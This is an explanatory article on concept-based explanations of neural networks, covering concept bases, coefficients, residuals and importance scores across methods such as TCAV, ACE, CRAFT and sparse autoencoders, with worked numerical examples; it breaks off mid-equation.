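# Explaining a neural network with a concept basis: concept coefficients, signal functions and concept importance

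## From activations to concepts: the background

Concept-based explanation methods explain a neural network's output in terms of things people have words for, such as stripes or grass, instead of pixels or the raw numbers inside the network. They work on an already trained network and leave it unchanged, which the literature calls post-hoc explanation. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The usual test bed is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

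### Layers, activations and logits

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The first layer receives the input, such as the colour values of an image's pixels, and the last layer produces the output. The list that a chosen layer produces for one input is the activation of that input, written a. If the list has p entries, the activation is a point in the p-dimensional space R^p, called the latent space of the layer. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the layer just before the class scores has p = 2,048.

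People cannot read an activation vector directly. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulty as a mismatch between a vector space whose axes are pixel values and neural activations and one whose axes are human concepts. An interpretation is a map from the first space to the second. The simplest map would pair each entry of the activation vector with one concept, so that a single unit stood for wheels. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is often too simple, because networks spread information over many units. A direction in latent space, with a weight for each unit, captures a spread-out concept better, so the methods below search for vectors rather than single neurons.

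The end of a classifier is much simpler than the rest. The penultimate layer passes its activation to a final linear layer, which computes a logit for each class. For "zebra", it multiplies each of the activation's p entries by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It does the same for every other class, using different weights for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

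Explanations usually account for a class's logit rather than its probability. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), for example, removes the softmax before explaining anything. This is practical because the logit for "zebra" depends only on the activation and the weights for that class, whereas the probability also depends on the logits of all the other classes, so it can fall merely because the logit for "horse" rose.

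### Splitting the network in two

To explain an output through one layer, an analyst splits the network directly after that layer. The first part, h, maps the input x to the activation a = h(x). The second part, g, computes the number to be explained, g(a), from the activation. This is the notation of *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023), which brought the methods described below into one general form. In most of the paper, g returns the classifier's whole output. To compute importance, the paper narrows g to a function that returns a single number, such as the logit of one class or a cosine similarity with a sentence. An explanation needs this narrower g because it has to explain a particular number.

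Running h and then g is the same computation as running the whole network. Splitting the network lets us alter a, run g on the altered vector and see how the output changes, without going back to the image. This split has become standard, and *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) still treats post-hoc methods as explanations of a fixed model that splits into a latent space, h and g. Some papers swap the letters, using g for the first part and h for the second.

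The network can be cut at different layers. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, and later ones respond more to objects and their parts. If the cut is at the penultimate layer, g is linear, so a step of a given length in a given direction changes the logit by the same amount for every image. With an earlier cut, g contains nonlinear layers, and the effect of the same step varies between images. Zhang and colleagues chose the last layer for this reason. Fel and colleagues later measured a ResNet50 block by block and found that both the quality of the concepts and the accuracy of their scores tended to be higher near the end of the network.

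At a late cut, however, concepts that were distinct in earlier layers may have merged. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) notes that this happens because a classifier has to pull all images of a class together by its final layer in order to separate the classes. When people cannot make sense of a concept, *CRAFT* decomposes it again in an earlier layer. To test this, volunteers were asked to spot the odd one out among five image crops. With the finer sub-concepts, accuracy rose from 61% to 67% among people without a background in computer vision. It also rose from 70% to 75% among machine-learning experts, but that gain was not statistically significant. On this evidence, the second decomposition may help, but only a little.

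### What a heatmap leaves out

Before concept-based explanations, the common way to explain an image classifier was to score each pixel by its contribution to the output. These attribution methods display the scores as a heatmap over the image. The heatmap shows where the influential pixels are, but not whether the classifier responded to their colour, texture or shape, or to the object as a whole.

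Fel and colleagues open the CRAFT paper with a ResNet50 that classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. A conventional heatmap marks the regions that influenced the score, but it doesn't show why an astronaut should resemble a shovel. The concept-based explanation of the same error has two main components, which the researchers identify as "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in ImageNet's pictures of shovels, and people who clear snow from a driveway often wear ski pants, which helps explain the mistake. The method supplies only vectors and example crops, so the researchers named each concept by looking at the image crops that match it most strongly.

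Experimental evidence also suggests that people misread heatmaps. Kim and colleagues built a set of images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a written caption in each picture, and trained four networks on versions of the set with different rates of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each relied on the image or the caption. Finally, they showed heatmaps from two of these networks to 50 online workers and asked how important the image and the caption were. The workers correctly identified which was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

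This is a poor result for heatmaps, but it covers only two heatmap methods and one artificial task. Kim and colleagues compared the concept scores directly with the ground truth and found that the scores followed it closely, but they did not include the scores in the human test. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, a later review by Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), reports that people given concept scores almost always identified what the model relied on.

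### From chosen concepts to extracted ones

The concept scores in that experiment came from Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in the same paper. An analyst chooses a concept and defines it through examples. For "striped", the analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, and passes both sets through h. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The score is the share of a class's images whose logit rises when the activation moves slightly in that direction.

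The examples can come from outside the network's training data, and few are needed. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other tested concepts did. But TCAV tests only the concepts that people choose. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, object that the number of possible concepts is unlimited and that people may fail to pick the right ones.

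Their own method, ACE, therefore finds concepts without labels. It cuts about 50 images of a class into segments at three resolutions to capture textures, object parts and whole objects. It resizes each segment, runs it through the network and clusters the resulting activations. It then removes outliers, treats each remaining cluster as a concept and gives it a TCAV score. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers inspected 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. An analyst who picked the concepts by hand might well have tested the ball without thinking of the jersey.

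ACE has drawn several objections. Each segment can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows two things, and the outlier step discards an unknown amount of information. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the segmentation algorithm groups pixels without reference to what the network has learned, so ACE explains regions of the image more than concepts inside the network. Resized segments also differ from the complex images the network saw in training, so its activations for them may be atypical.

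Zhang and colleagues replaced the clustering with matrix factorisation, which writes each activation as a sum of a few learned vectors. Their method, ICE, works on the activations of whole images and gives each concept a graded amount instead of a yes or no. It is also invertible, so one can rebuild an approximate activation from the amounts, run g on it and compare the result with the original prediction. With 30 or more concepts, using the rebuilt activations lowered classification accuracy by 2 to 5%, so the concepts captured most, but not all, of the information the classifier needed.

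CRAFT also uses factorisation, but applies it to random crops of images. Fel and colleagues take all the images that the model assigned to a class, including those it misclassified, because an explanation drawn only from correct answers would miss the model's biases. They also tested whether such explanations help people predict what a model will do on new images, dividing people's accuracy by that of a baseline group who received no explanation. On a husky-or-wolf classifier with a known bias, CRAFT scored 1.53, against 1.34 for the best heatmap and 1.15 for ACE. On a task with images of leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15 and the best heatmaps 1.13. On a third task, with two similar species of fox, no method beat the baseline, and CRAFT scored 0.87, somewhat worse than no explanation. These results make a good case for concepts over heatmaps when a model follows a rule that people can name, but the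 advantage is unproven for subtle failures.

Naming concepts remains an open problem. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) describes the concepts from this line of work as faithful to the model but unnamed, and proposes using CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to tie each concept to a phrase from the start.

### Describing an activation and mattering to the output

Fel and colleagues observed that ACE, ICE and CRAFT all consist of the same two steps. The first step extracts concepts by collecting the activations of many images of one class and deriving a small set of concept vectors from them. The second step scores each concept by how much it influences the classifier's output for that class. TCAV has the same two steps, except that a person carries out the first.

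The second step is necessary because the concepts that best describe an activation may not be the ones that drive the output. The 2023 framework illustrates this with the St Bernard. Photographs of these dogs often show grass, so a concept vector for grass may be important for reconstructing the activations accurately, even though the network may not need the grass to classify the picture as a St Bernard. Extraction depends only on a, not on g. If g gives almost no weight to the grass direction, removing the grass from the activation would hardly change the logit.

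The St Bernard example is only an illustration, but Ghorbani and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained network. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van and forms a coherent cluster, so ACE extracts it as a concept. But asphalt receives a low importance score, while the lettering "Police" receives a high one.

Extraction can also miss a concept that the classifier uses. Some extraction methods find the directions in which activations vary most. A dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog adds little variation, so these methods may miss it even if the classifier depends on it heavily. Scoring cannot fix this, because it only ranks the concepts that extraction has found.

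*FACE* (2025) responds to this weakness by changing the extraction step. It adds a term to the factorisation that keeps the concepts consistent with the model's predictions, so that they do more than compress the directions of highest variance. FACE still ranks its concepts by importance afterwards, so better extraction does not remove the need for ranking.

For the scoring, the older pixel methods turn out to be useful again. Yeh and colleagues noted that any method which attributes an output to input features can do the same for concepts, if one treats the concepts as the features. Fel and colleagues developed this into a general scheme with four objects:

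- The concept basis, V, is the set of k concept vectors that serve to rewrite activations.
- The concept coefficients, u, are the k numbers that say how much of each concept vector goes into one activation.
- The signal function, g, maps the latent space to the single number whose value is to be explained.
- The importance score, φ_i, is a number for the influence of concept i on that signal.

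## The concept basis

To extract concepts, an analyst runs n images, or crops of images, through h and stacks the activations as the rows of a matrix A, which has n rows and p columns. The aim is to approximate A by the product of two smaller matrices. V holds the k concept vectors as its columns. U holds the concept coefficients, with one row of k numbers for each image. The analyst looks for the U and V that minimise the squared error

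‖A − UV^T‖²,

which is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A − UV^T. Each row of A − UV^T is the residual of one image, the part of its activation that the concepts fail to rebuild.

Engineers and statisticians have studied this problem for decades under the name dictionary learning, where V is the dictionary. Fel and colleagues showed in 2023 that ACE, ICE and CRAFT all solve this problem and differ only in the constraints they place on U and V. Some constraint is necessary because many pairs of matrices have the same product. The choice of constraint therefore largely determines what a concept vector means.

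### Four constraints

K-means clustering, which ACE uses, assigns each activation to exactly one concept. Each concept vector is the average of a cluster of similar activations. Every row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so UV^T replaces each activation with the average of its cluster. This keeps the rebuilt activations close to ones the network produces, but, as with ACE's segments, an activation cannot combine several concepts.

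Principal component analysis (PCA), one of the options in ICE, requires the concept vectors to have length one and be perpendicular to each other (V^T V = I). The first vector points in the direction in which the activations vary most, the next in the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. No other k vectors achieve a smaller squared error (the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem). But PCA can miss a concept that is always present, such as the dog's head. It also allows negative coefficients, so it can rebuild an activation by adding too much of one vector and subtracting some of another. The rebuilt activation may contain negative numbers even at a layer that never outputs any. There is also little reason to expect concepts to be perpendicular. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, point out that nothing in a network's training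 forces related concepts, such as the parts of an animal, into perpendicular directions.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which CRAFT uses and ICE offers, allows no negative numbers in U or V. It can only add vectors, so the vectors tend to represent parts, such as an ear or a patch of fur. An activation can contain several parts in different amounts, and the vectors may point in similar directions. Requiring the vectors to be perpendicular makes NMF equivalent to k-means, so one can think of NMF as a softer kind of clustering, in which an image belongs to several clusters to different degrees.

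A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the coefficients with a small neural network, the encoder, and allows at most K of them to be non-zero for any activation. K can be much smaller than k. A concept is then a pattern that is absent from most activations but useful for reconstructing the few that contain it. The encoder is non-linear, but the SAE still reconstructs the activation as the weighted sum uV^T. SAEs had only a small part in the 2023 framework. Fel and colleagues trained one with ten concepts to produce example crops but left SAEs out of their numerical comparison.

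### Why "basis" is a loose word

In linear algebra, a basis of R^p has exactly p vectors, and no vector in it is a weighted sum of the others. Every activation therefore has exactly one set of coefficients and no residual. A concept basis is seldom a basis in this sense. Ten vectors for one class of a ResNet50 span only ten of the 2,048 dimensions, so they normally leave a residual. Pooling ten vectors from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives 10,000 vectors, more than the number of dimensions, which makes the basis overcomplete. If its vectors span the space, an activation has infinitely many exact decompositions, and one needs a rule, such as sparsity, to choose among them.

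Overcomplete bases appeal to researchers partly because of the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network stores many more concepts than it has dimensions, that each concept is a direction almost perpendicular to the others, and that only a few concepts are active for any input. High-dimensional spaces have room for a great many such directions. If the hypothesis is right, an SAE with far more vectors than dimensions is a sensible way to look for these directions.

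### One class or all classes

ACE, ICE and CRAFT fit a separate basis for each class. This keeps each basis small enough to inspect and suits questions about a single class, such as what makes the network classify an image as a zebra. But the bases are not connected to each other, so an analyst has to compare the "grass" vector for St Bernards with the "grass" vector for oxen to find out whether they are the same concept.

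A shared basis uses activations from all classes, so a concept vector has the same meaning in every class, but it needs many more vectors to cover everything the network distinguishes. Fel and colleagues argue that requiring the vectors to be perpendicular suits a single class badly, because the last layers place that class's images close together, but may be useful for studying all classes together.

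*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fits one basis of 32,000 concepts to the 768-dimensional activations of DINOv2, a vision model from Meta that learned from images without labels. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small patches and computes an activation for each patch. The paper uses the basis to compare three tasks: classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth. The tasks can be compared directly because they share the same concept vectors. They used different concepts, often with little overlap, and classification used the widest range.

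### Discovered directions and named ones

One can also use TCAV's hand-defined vectors in the same formula by fixing V in advance and solving only for U. Each vector then has a name from the start, but the residual may be large because the vectors were not chosen to reconstruct the activations. Extraction keeps the residual small, but people then have to name the vectors it finds.

Vielhaben and colleagues also prefer discovered concepts because, they argue, a method that pushes its concepts towards ones people already know may make the model look more interpretable than it is. *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes a concept that an analyst would hardly have thought to collect pictures for. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, the basis includes an "elsewhere" concept, which is active on the patches around the animal but not on the animal itself. It disappears when the researchers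 remove the animal from the picture. Someone who looked only at the highlighted patches would probably name it "background" and wrongly conclude that the model relies on the scenery.

### The 2023 comparison

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, NMF and k-means at the penultimate layer of three convolutional image classifiers, EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. They used ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images per class. The ResNet50 results were:

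| Method | Relative error | Sparsity | Stability (lower is better) | Distance between distributions | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The paper defines sparsity as the share of coefficients that are not zero, but the values in the table behave like the share of zeros. By the paper's definition, k-means, with one non-zero coefficient per activation, should have the lowest value, and PCA, whose coefficients are almost never exactly zero, should be close to 1. The table shows the opposite. If the values are the share of zeros, 0.95 for k-means would fit a basis of 20 concepts, and NMF used a little over half of its concepts for a typical activation.

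To measure stability, the researchers repeatedly extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, matched the resulting vectors and computed their cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so higher values should indicate greater stability. But the table marks lower values as better, which suggests that it reports a distance, such as one minus the similarity. Either way, the paper describes PCA as highly unstable and the other two methods as stable.

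The last two columns compare rebuilt activations with real ones. One measures how far the rebuilt activations as a whole have shifted from the real ones, and the other measures how far a rebuilt activation lies from its nearest real neighbour.

Fel and colleagues chose NMF, and the results support it as a compromise. Its error is only 0.03 above that of PCA, which has the smallest possible error, and its concepts vary much less between subsets than PCA's do. The methods rank in the same order by error on the other two networks. But NMF is not the single best method in any column for ResNet50, so someone who cares most about stability could reasonably choose k-means.

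All the errors are also large. Under the usual definition, a relative error of 0.54 means the residual is about half as long as the activation. Much of the residual may not matter for classification, since Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier lost little accuracy when run on rebuilt activations.

The block-by-block measurements of the ResNet50 used the same three methods and measures. The results improved towards the last block, but part of that improvement may only reflect that the network's representations of a class's images vary little by then.

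### From NMF to sparse autoencoders

NMF works on a ResNet50 because the network applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, before the layer in question. Vision transformers usually have no such step at the end, and their activations contain both positive and negative numbers. NMF cannot represent the negative ones. If one entry of an activation is −2, for example, that entry alone adds at least 4 to the squared error regardless of the number of concepts, because every entry of UV^T is zero or more.

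Two variants avoid the problem. Semi-NMF requires non-negative coefficients but lets the concept vectors take any sign. Convex-NMF makes each concept vector a weighted average of real activations. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared both variants with SAEs on DINOv2, using 2,000 concepts and setting about 90% of the coefficients to zero. Semi-NMF's reconstructions reproduced 67% of the variation in the activations (R²) and convex-NMF's reproduced 55%. TopK, a standard SAE that keeps only the largest coefficients, reached 90%.

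SAEs are also easier to train on large sets of activations, such as the more than 250 million patch activations that DINOv2 produces in a single pass over ImageNet. They train on small batches, using the same software as any other neural network.

Their weakness is that the concepts they find depend on the random seed, which makes their explanations hard to trust. When the researchers retrained the same TopK SAE on the same data with only the seed changed, the average cosine similarity between matched concept vectors was 0.54, compared with about 0.93 for the two NMF variants. (Higher values are better here, unlike in the 2023 table.) In one pair of runs, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in the other. The researchers suggest, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts survive and half are new, but the average could also mean that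 most survive in a distorted form.

One remedy is to restrict where concept vectors can lie. The method first summarises the activations as 32,000 cluster centres. Each concept vector must be a weighted average of these centres, with non-negative weights that add up to one, plus a small correction. This keeps the vectors close to the region that real activations occupy. This "relaxed archetypal" SAE rebuilt the DINOv2 activations almost as well as TopK (R² of 89.3% against 89.5%), and its stability rose to 0.93.

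A stable concept can still be wrong, so the researchers also tested the methods on collages of four known objects, such as different gems. They gave each method exactly as many concepts as there were kinds of object, then checked whether a single concept could be used to detect each kind. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE reached 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK and 83% for semi-NMF. This is strong evidence for the constraint in a simple setting, but the number of concepts in real photographs is not known in advance.

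However, the method's basis contains at least one pair of near-duplicate vectors. Its two most similar vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK. If two such vectors represent the same concept, a ranking may list that concept twice.

The 32,000 concepts of *Into the Rabbit Hull* come from an SAE of this archetypal kind. The SAE rebuilds each patch from eight active concepts and reaches an R² above 88%. The basis has about 42 times as many vectors as dimensions, so it is a good test of the linear representation hypothesis, and the results are mixed. Most vectors are nearly perpendicular, as the hypothesis predicts, but more of them form tight clusters than random vectors would. Some pairs point in almost exactly opposite directions, such as the vectors for white shirts and black shirts, because the coefficients cannot be negative and the SAE needs two vectors to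 cover both ends of one scale. Three concepts are active across the whole dataset instead of rarely, and they encode whether a patch lies at the left, right or bottom of the image.

### Subspaces as concepts

All the methods so far represent a concept as a single direction, which can only be present to a greater or lesser degree. Vielhaben and colleagues rank ways of representing a concept by their flexibility. The most restrictive option equates each concept with one unit of the network. Allowing perpendicular directions, as PCA does, is more flexible, and allowing directions at any angle is more flexible still. The most flexible option represents a concept as a subspace, which is a plane or higher-dimensional space spanned by several vectors. A subspace for wheels could hold car wheels and bicycle wheels at different points.

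To find subspaces, MCD writes each activation as a weighted sum of as few other activations as possible. The activations in each sum tend to come from the same subspace as the activation they reconstruct, so the method can use the sums to group activations into clusters. PCA on each cluster then gives the vectors that span its subspace. Whatever the subspaces together don't cover becomes one extra concept, so the parts always add up to the original activation.

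The researchers counted how many concepts each method needs to account for half the squared length of a class's weight vector, the list of weights that turns an activation into that class's logit. On a ResNet50 with an improved training procedure, MCD needed 4.8 subspaces on average, while PCA needed 146.7 directions. But the average subspace had 44 dimensions, and multiplying the two averages gives about 212 dimensions for MCD, more than PCA used. MCD gives people far fewer concepts to inspect, but a 44-dimensional concept is harder to convey with a few example images than a single direction.

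MCD worked poorly when its subspaces were constrained to be perpendicular. One concept accounted for nearly all of the logit, and the others were barely active. This version could not separate a golden retriever's head from its fur, whereas the unconstrained version could.

The number of concepts needed to explain a network also depends on how it was trained. For the class "beach wagon", five subspaces covered 89% of the weight vector in the original ResNet50 but only 49% in the version with the same architecture and improved training.

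### Curved concepts

A subspace is flat, but some concepts seem to lie along smooth curves or curved surfaces, which mathematicians call manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentences from templates in which little changed except one quantity, such as the day of the week, and recorded the activations at layer 19. The activations for the days formed a loop. Those for colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension.

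Templates hold almost everything else constant, so they may make the shapes look tidier than they are in ordinary text. But the shapes do seem to affect the model's output. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to the centre of the "Thursday" cluster, the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly.

An SAE can represent a loop in two ways. A small group of concept vectors can span the flat space that contains the loop, so that all of them are active at every point and only their amounts change. Alternatively, each vector can respond to one stretch of the loop. Bhalla and colleagues found that trained SAEs do some of both, with many redundant vectors, and call the result dilution. In an artificial test with known shapes, SAEs recovered the shapes best with about four active coefficients, and worse with fewer or more. In a concept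 ranking, the importance of "day of the week" may therefore be scattered over several entries, none of which looks like a day of the week.

Curved concepts offer another possible explanation for the instability of SAEs. Many different sets of vectors can cover a loop equally well, so two training runs can produce different vectors without either being wrong. If this is the cause, the archetypal constraint makes runs agree on one set, which helps in reproducing an explanation but does not make those vectors the units the model itself uses.

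*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that concepts in vision transformers are bounded regions, and that an activation is a sum of several mixtures. For example, one mixture might place it near "rabbit" among animals and another near "brown" among colours. The idea has some basis in how attention heads, the components that pass information between patches, work. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds these outputs together. The researchers found that mixtures of only ten reference points per image could rebuild the image's patches as well as the SAE. They consider such results compatible with the proposal but not proof of it, since other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

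How much curvature matters for an explanation depends on which layer's activations it uses. Vielhaben and colleagues note that if only a linear layer follows, the model can use only flat subspaces. At the penultimate layer of a classifier, a weighted sum of concept vectors can therefore account for the logit even if the activations lie on a curve. At an earlier layer, later non-linear layers can respond to the curve itself.

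## Concept coefficients

After choosing the concept vectors, an analyst can describe any activation by its concept coefficients u, which are its coordinates in the concept basis:

a ≈ uV^T = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_k v_k.

A latent space with two dimensions is enough to show how this works. Let the concept vector for fur be v₁ = (1, 0) and the one for snow be v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, but they are not perpendicular, since their inner product is 0.6. Suppose a photograph of a husky in the snow has the coefficients u = (2, 1), which means two units of fur and one of snow. Its activation is then

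a = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

In practice the calculation runs the other way. The network produces a, and the analyst has to work out u.

### Finding the coefficients of a new input

The way to compute u depends on the extraction method. The rule is simplest for PCA, where each coefficient is the inner product of the activation with the corresponding concept vector, so u = aV. If the analyst subtracted the average activation before running PCA, they must also subtract that average from the new activation.

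With k-means, the analyst finds the cluster centre nearest to the activation and gives that concept a coefficient of 1 and all others 0. If fur and snow were cluster centres, the husky's activation would be 1.79 away from fur and 2 away from snow, so u would be (1, 0) and the description would omit the snow.

For NMF, the analyst keeps V fixed and finds the non-negative u that minimises ‖a − uV^T‖², which is a non-negative least squares problem. Fel and colleagues solve it in CRAFT to apply a basis learned from crops to new inputs, including whole images. For the husky, the solution is exactly (2, 1). The activation (0.5, 1) has no exact non-negative solution, because matching it would require −0.25 of fur and 1.25 of snow. The best non-negative solution is no fur and 1.1 of snow, which rebuilds the activation as (0.66, 0.88).

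In general, a computer has to solve this problem separately for every input. The coefficients are a non-linear function of the activation, although rebuilding the activation from them is linear. In the 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues suggest that this non-linearity, which k-means shares and PCA lacks, may be essential for finding good concepts, but they do not test this. The non-linearity also makes it harder to trace a coefficient back to the pixels behind it. To draw a heatmap for each concept, CRAFT needs implicit differentiation, which calculates how the solution of an optimisation problem changes with its inputs.

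An SAE avoids the optimisation. Its encoder computes all the coefficients in one pass:

u = σ(aW + b).

W has one column of weights per concept, and b holds one constant per concept. σ is a function, such as ReLU or TopK, that sets some of the results to zero. Most SAEs also add a constant vector to uV^T when they reconstruct the activation.

One pass through the encoder is fast, but it may not give the best coefficients. Suppose the encoder has the weights (1, −0.75) for fur and (0, 1.25) for snow, no constants and a ReLU. It gives the correct coefficients for the husky, (2, 1). For the activation (0.5, 1), however, it gives (0, 1.25), which rebuilds the activation as (0.75, 1), an error of 0.25. The least squares solution has an error of 0.2.

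An image can have one set of coefficients or many. A convolutional network computes an activation for each position in the image. CRAFT averages these activations before decomposing them, so each crop has a single set of coefficients. ICE decomposes the activation at each position, so each position has its own coefficients, which show where a concept occurs.

### The residual

For a single activation, the residual is r = a − uV^T. It is zero for the husky because the two concept vectors span the whole plane. Suppose the latent space had a third dimension in which both concept vectors were zero, and the husky's activation were (2.6, 0.8, 0.5). The best coefficients would still be (2, 1), and the residual would be (0, 0, 0.5).

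A concept score cannot account for the residual, because the score measures what happens to the output when a coefficient changes, and the residual does not depend on any coefficient. This is easiest to see at the penultimate layer. If w holds the classifier's weights for a class and c is the constant, the logit is

a·w + c = u₁(v₁·w) + … + u_k(v_k·w) + r·w + c.

Each concept has its own term, and so does the residual. If the weight for the third dimension were 4, the residual would add 2 to the husky's logit, and the scores for fur and snow would not include those 2 points. Vielhaben and colleagues treat the residual as an extra concept, which gives it a score but no clear meaning.

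The length of the residual is a poor guide to its importance. A long residual contributes nothing if it is perpendicular to w, and a short one can matter a great deal if w has a large weight in its direction. So it helps to run the model on rebuilt activations as well as measure the error. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) did both for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight SAEs on the activations of one layer, with between 768 and 98,304 concepts. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 for the smallest to 1.14 for the largest. Setting the activations to zero makes the model much worse at predicting text, and using rebuilt activations instead recovered 91.5% of the lost performance with the smallest SAE and 98.0% with the largest. The residual therefore still contained information the model used,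 even with the largest SAE.

Sometimes the residual contains a concept that the basis lacks. The SAE with 1,536 concepts had one for the phrase "make sure", but the SAE with 768 concepts had nothing similar, so a ranking based on the smaller SAE could not list it. On text where this concept was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. Such text seems to be harder for both SAEs, but the increase in error was about twice as large for the one without the concept.

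### Encoding and decoding directions

The coefficients, which measure how much of each concept an activation contains, equal its inner products with the concept vectors only if the basis is orthonormal, meaning that its vectors are perpendicular and have length one, as in PCA. The husky's coefficients are 2 for fur and 1 for snow, but its inner products are 2.6 and 2.2. The fur and snow vectors have an inner product of 0.6 with each other, so the one unit of snow adds 0.6 to the inner product for fur, and the two units of fur add 1.2 to the inner product for snow.

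In any other basis, a concept needs two directions. The encoding direction is the concept vector itself, and adding it to an activation adds more of the concept. The decoding direction is used to read the concept back out. For fur, it must have an inner product of 1 with the fur vector and 0 with the snow vector, which gives (1, −0.75). The same reasoning gives (0, 1.25) for snow.

| Concept | Encoding direction | Decoding direction | Inner product of a with encoding direction | Inner product of a with decoding direction |
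|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 2.6 | 2 |
| Snow | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 2.2 | 1 |

In the SAE example above, the decoding directions are the encoder's weights. An SAE learns these reading directions in the encoder and its writing directions in V.

Confusing a concept's vector with its decoding direction can confound an experiment. Adding the fur vector to an activation raises the fur coefficient by 1 and leaves the snow coefficient unchanged. Adding the decoding direction for fur raises the fur coefficient by 1.56 and lowers the snow coefficient by 0.94, so any change in the output could be due to either. TCAV can have this problem because it moves the activation along a decoding direction, the one its classifier uses to detect the concept.

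Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn the encoding and decoding directions together. Their method trains concept detectors without labels, so that each image patch activates only a few of them, and uses each detector's weights as a decoding direction. It does not try to reconstruct activations. To estimate the encoding direction, it measures how the activation varies with the detector's reading (the covariance of the two, divided by the variance of the reading).

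This estimate uses only patches that contain the concept. Many concepts exclude each other. For example, a patch of a car is rarely also a patch of a tree, so including patches without cars would mix "less tree" into the direction for "car". Another training term pushes each decoding direction to be perpendicular to the encoding directions of all the other concepts, which is the condition required in the fur and snow example.

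The researchers first tested the method on artificial activations with eight dimensions, three known concepts and two sources of noise. The detectors identified all three concepts perfectly, and the encoding directions matched the true ones. The estimated concept amounts had a root-mean-square error of 0.06, for true amounts between 0 and 5. Without the perpendicularity term, the error rose to 0.31 and the encoding directions became less accurate. This was a favourable test because the data follow the model the method assumes.

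Real networks have no known true directions to compare with, so the researchers started from images that contained a concept, altered the pixels to increase the detector's reading, and recorded which way the activation moved. If the detector and its encoding direction are right, the activation should move along the encoding direction. On two image classifiers, about 90% of the encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the observed movement. This held even for a version trained without the perpendicularity term, so that term may matter less in practice than in the artificial test.

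Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared the detectors with PCA and NMF on a ResNet18 trained to recognise places, using 384 directions for each method. The new directions were easier to name. When a detector marked a patch as containing its concept, it was right 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% for NMF and 26% for PCA. But the network's predictions were less sensitive to the new directions, with a sensitivity score of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.68 for NMF and 0.73 for PCA.

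With both directions, one can calculate how much a concept in one patch contributes to a class. The encoding direction shows how strongly the class's logit responds to the concept, and the decoding direction shows how much of the concept the patch contains. Multiplying these two quantities gives the contribution. Doumanoglou and colleagues use these products to split a logit into concept contributions, but this also leaves an unexplained residual.

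### What the activation leaves undetermined

A concept's coefficient depends on the length of its concept vector as well as on the activation. With a fur vector of (1, 0), the activation (2.6, 0.8) consists of two units of fur and one of snow. If the fur vector is doubled to (2, 0), its coefficient halves to 1 and the activation stays the same. Coefficients of different concepts are therefore comparable only if the concept vectors have the same length.

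In the basis (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same activation has the coefficients 2.6 and 0.8. The first vector is still the fur vector, but its coefficient has risen from 2 to 2.6 because it now includes the part of the snow contribution that points in the fur direction, which the new second vector does not cover. A concept's coefficient therefore depends on which other concepts are in the basis, and its place in a ranking may too.

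The same holds for a whole set of activations. For any invertible k × k matrix M,

UV^T = (UM)(M⁻¹V^T),

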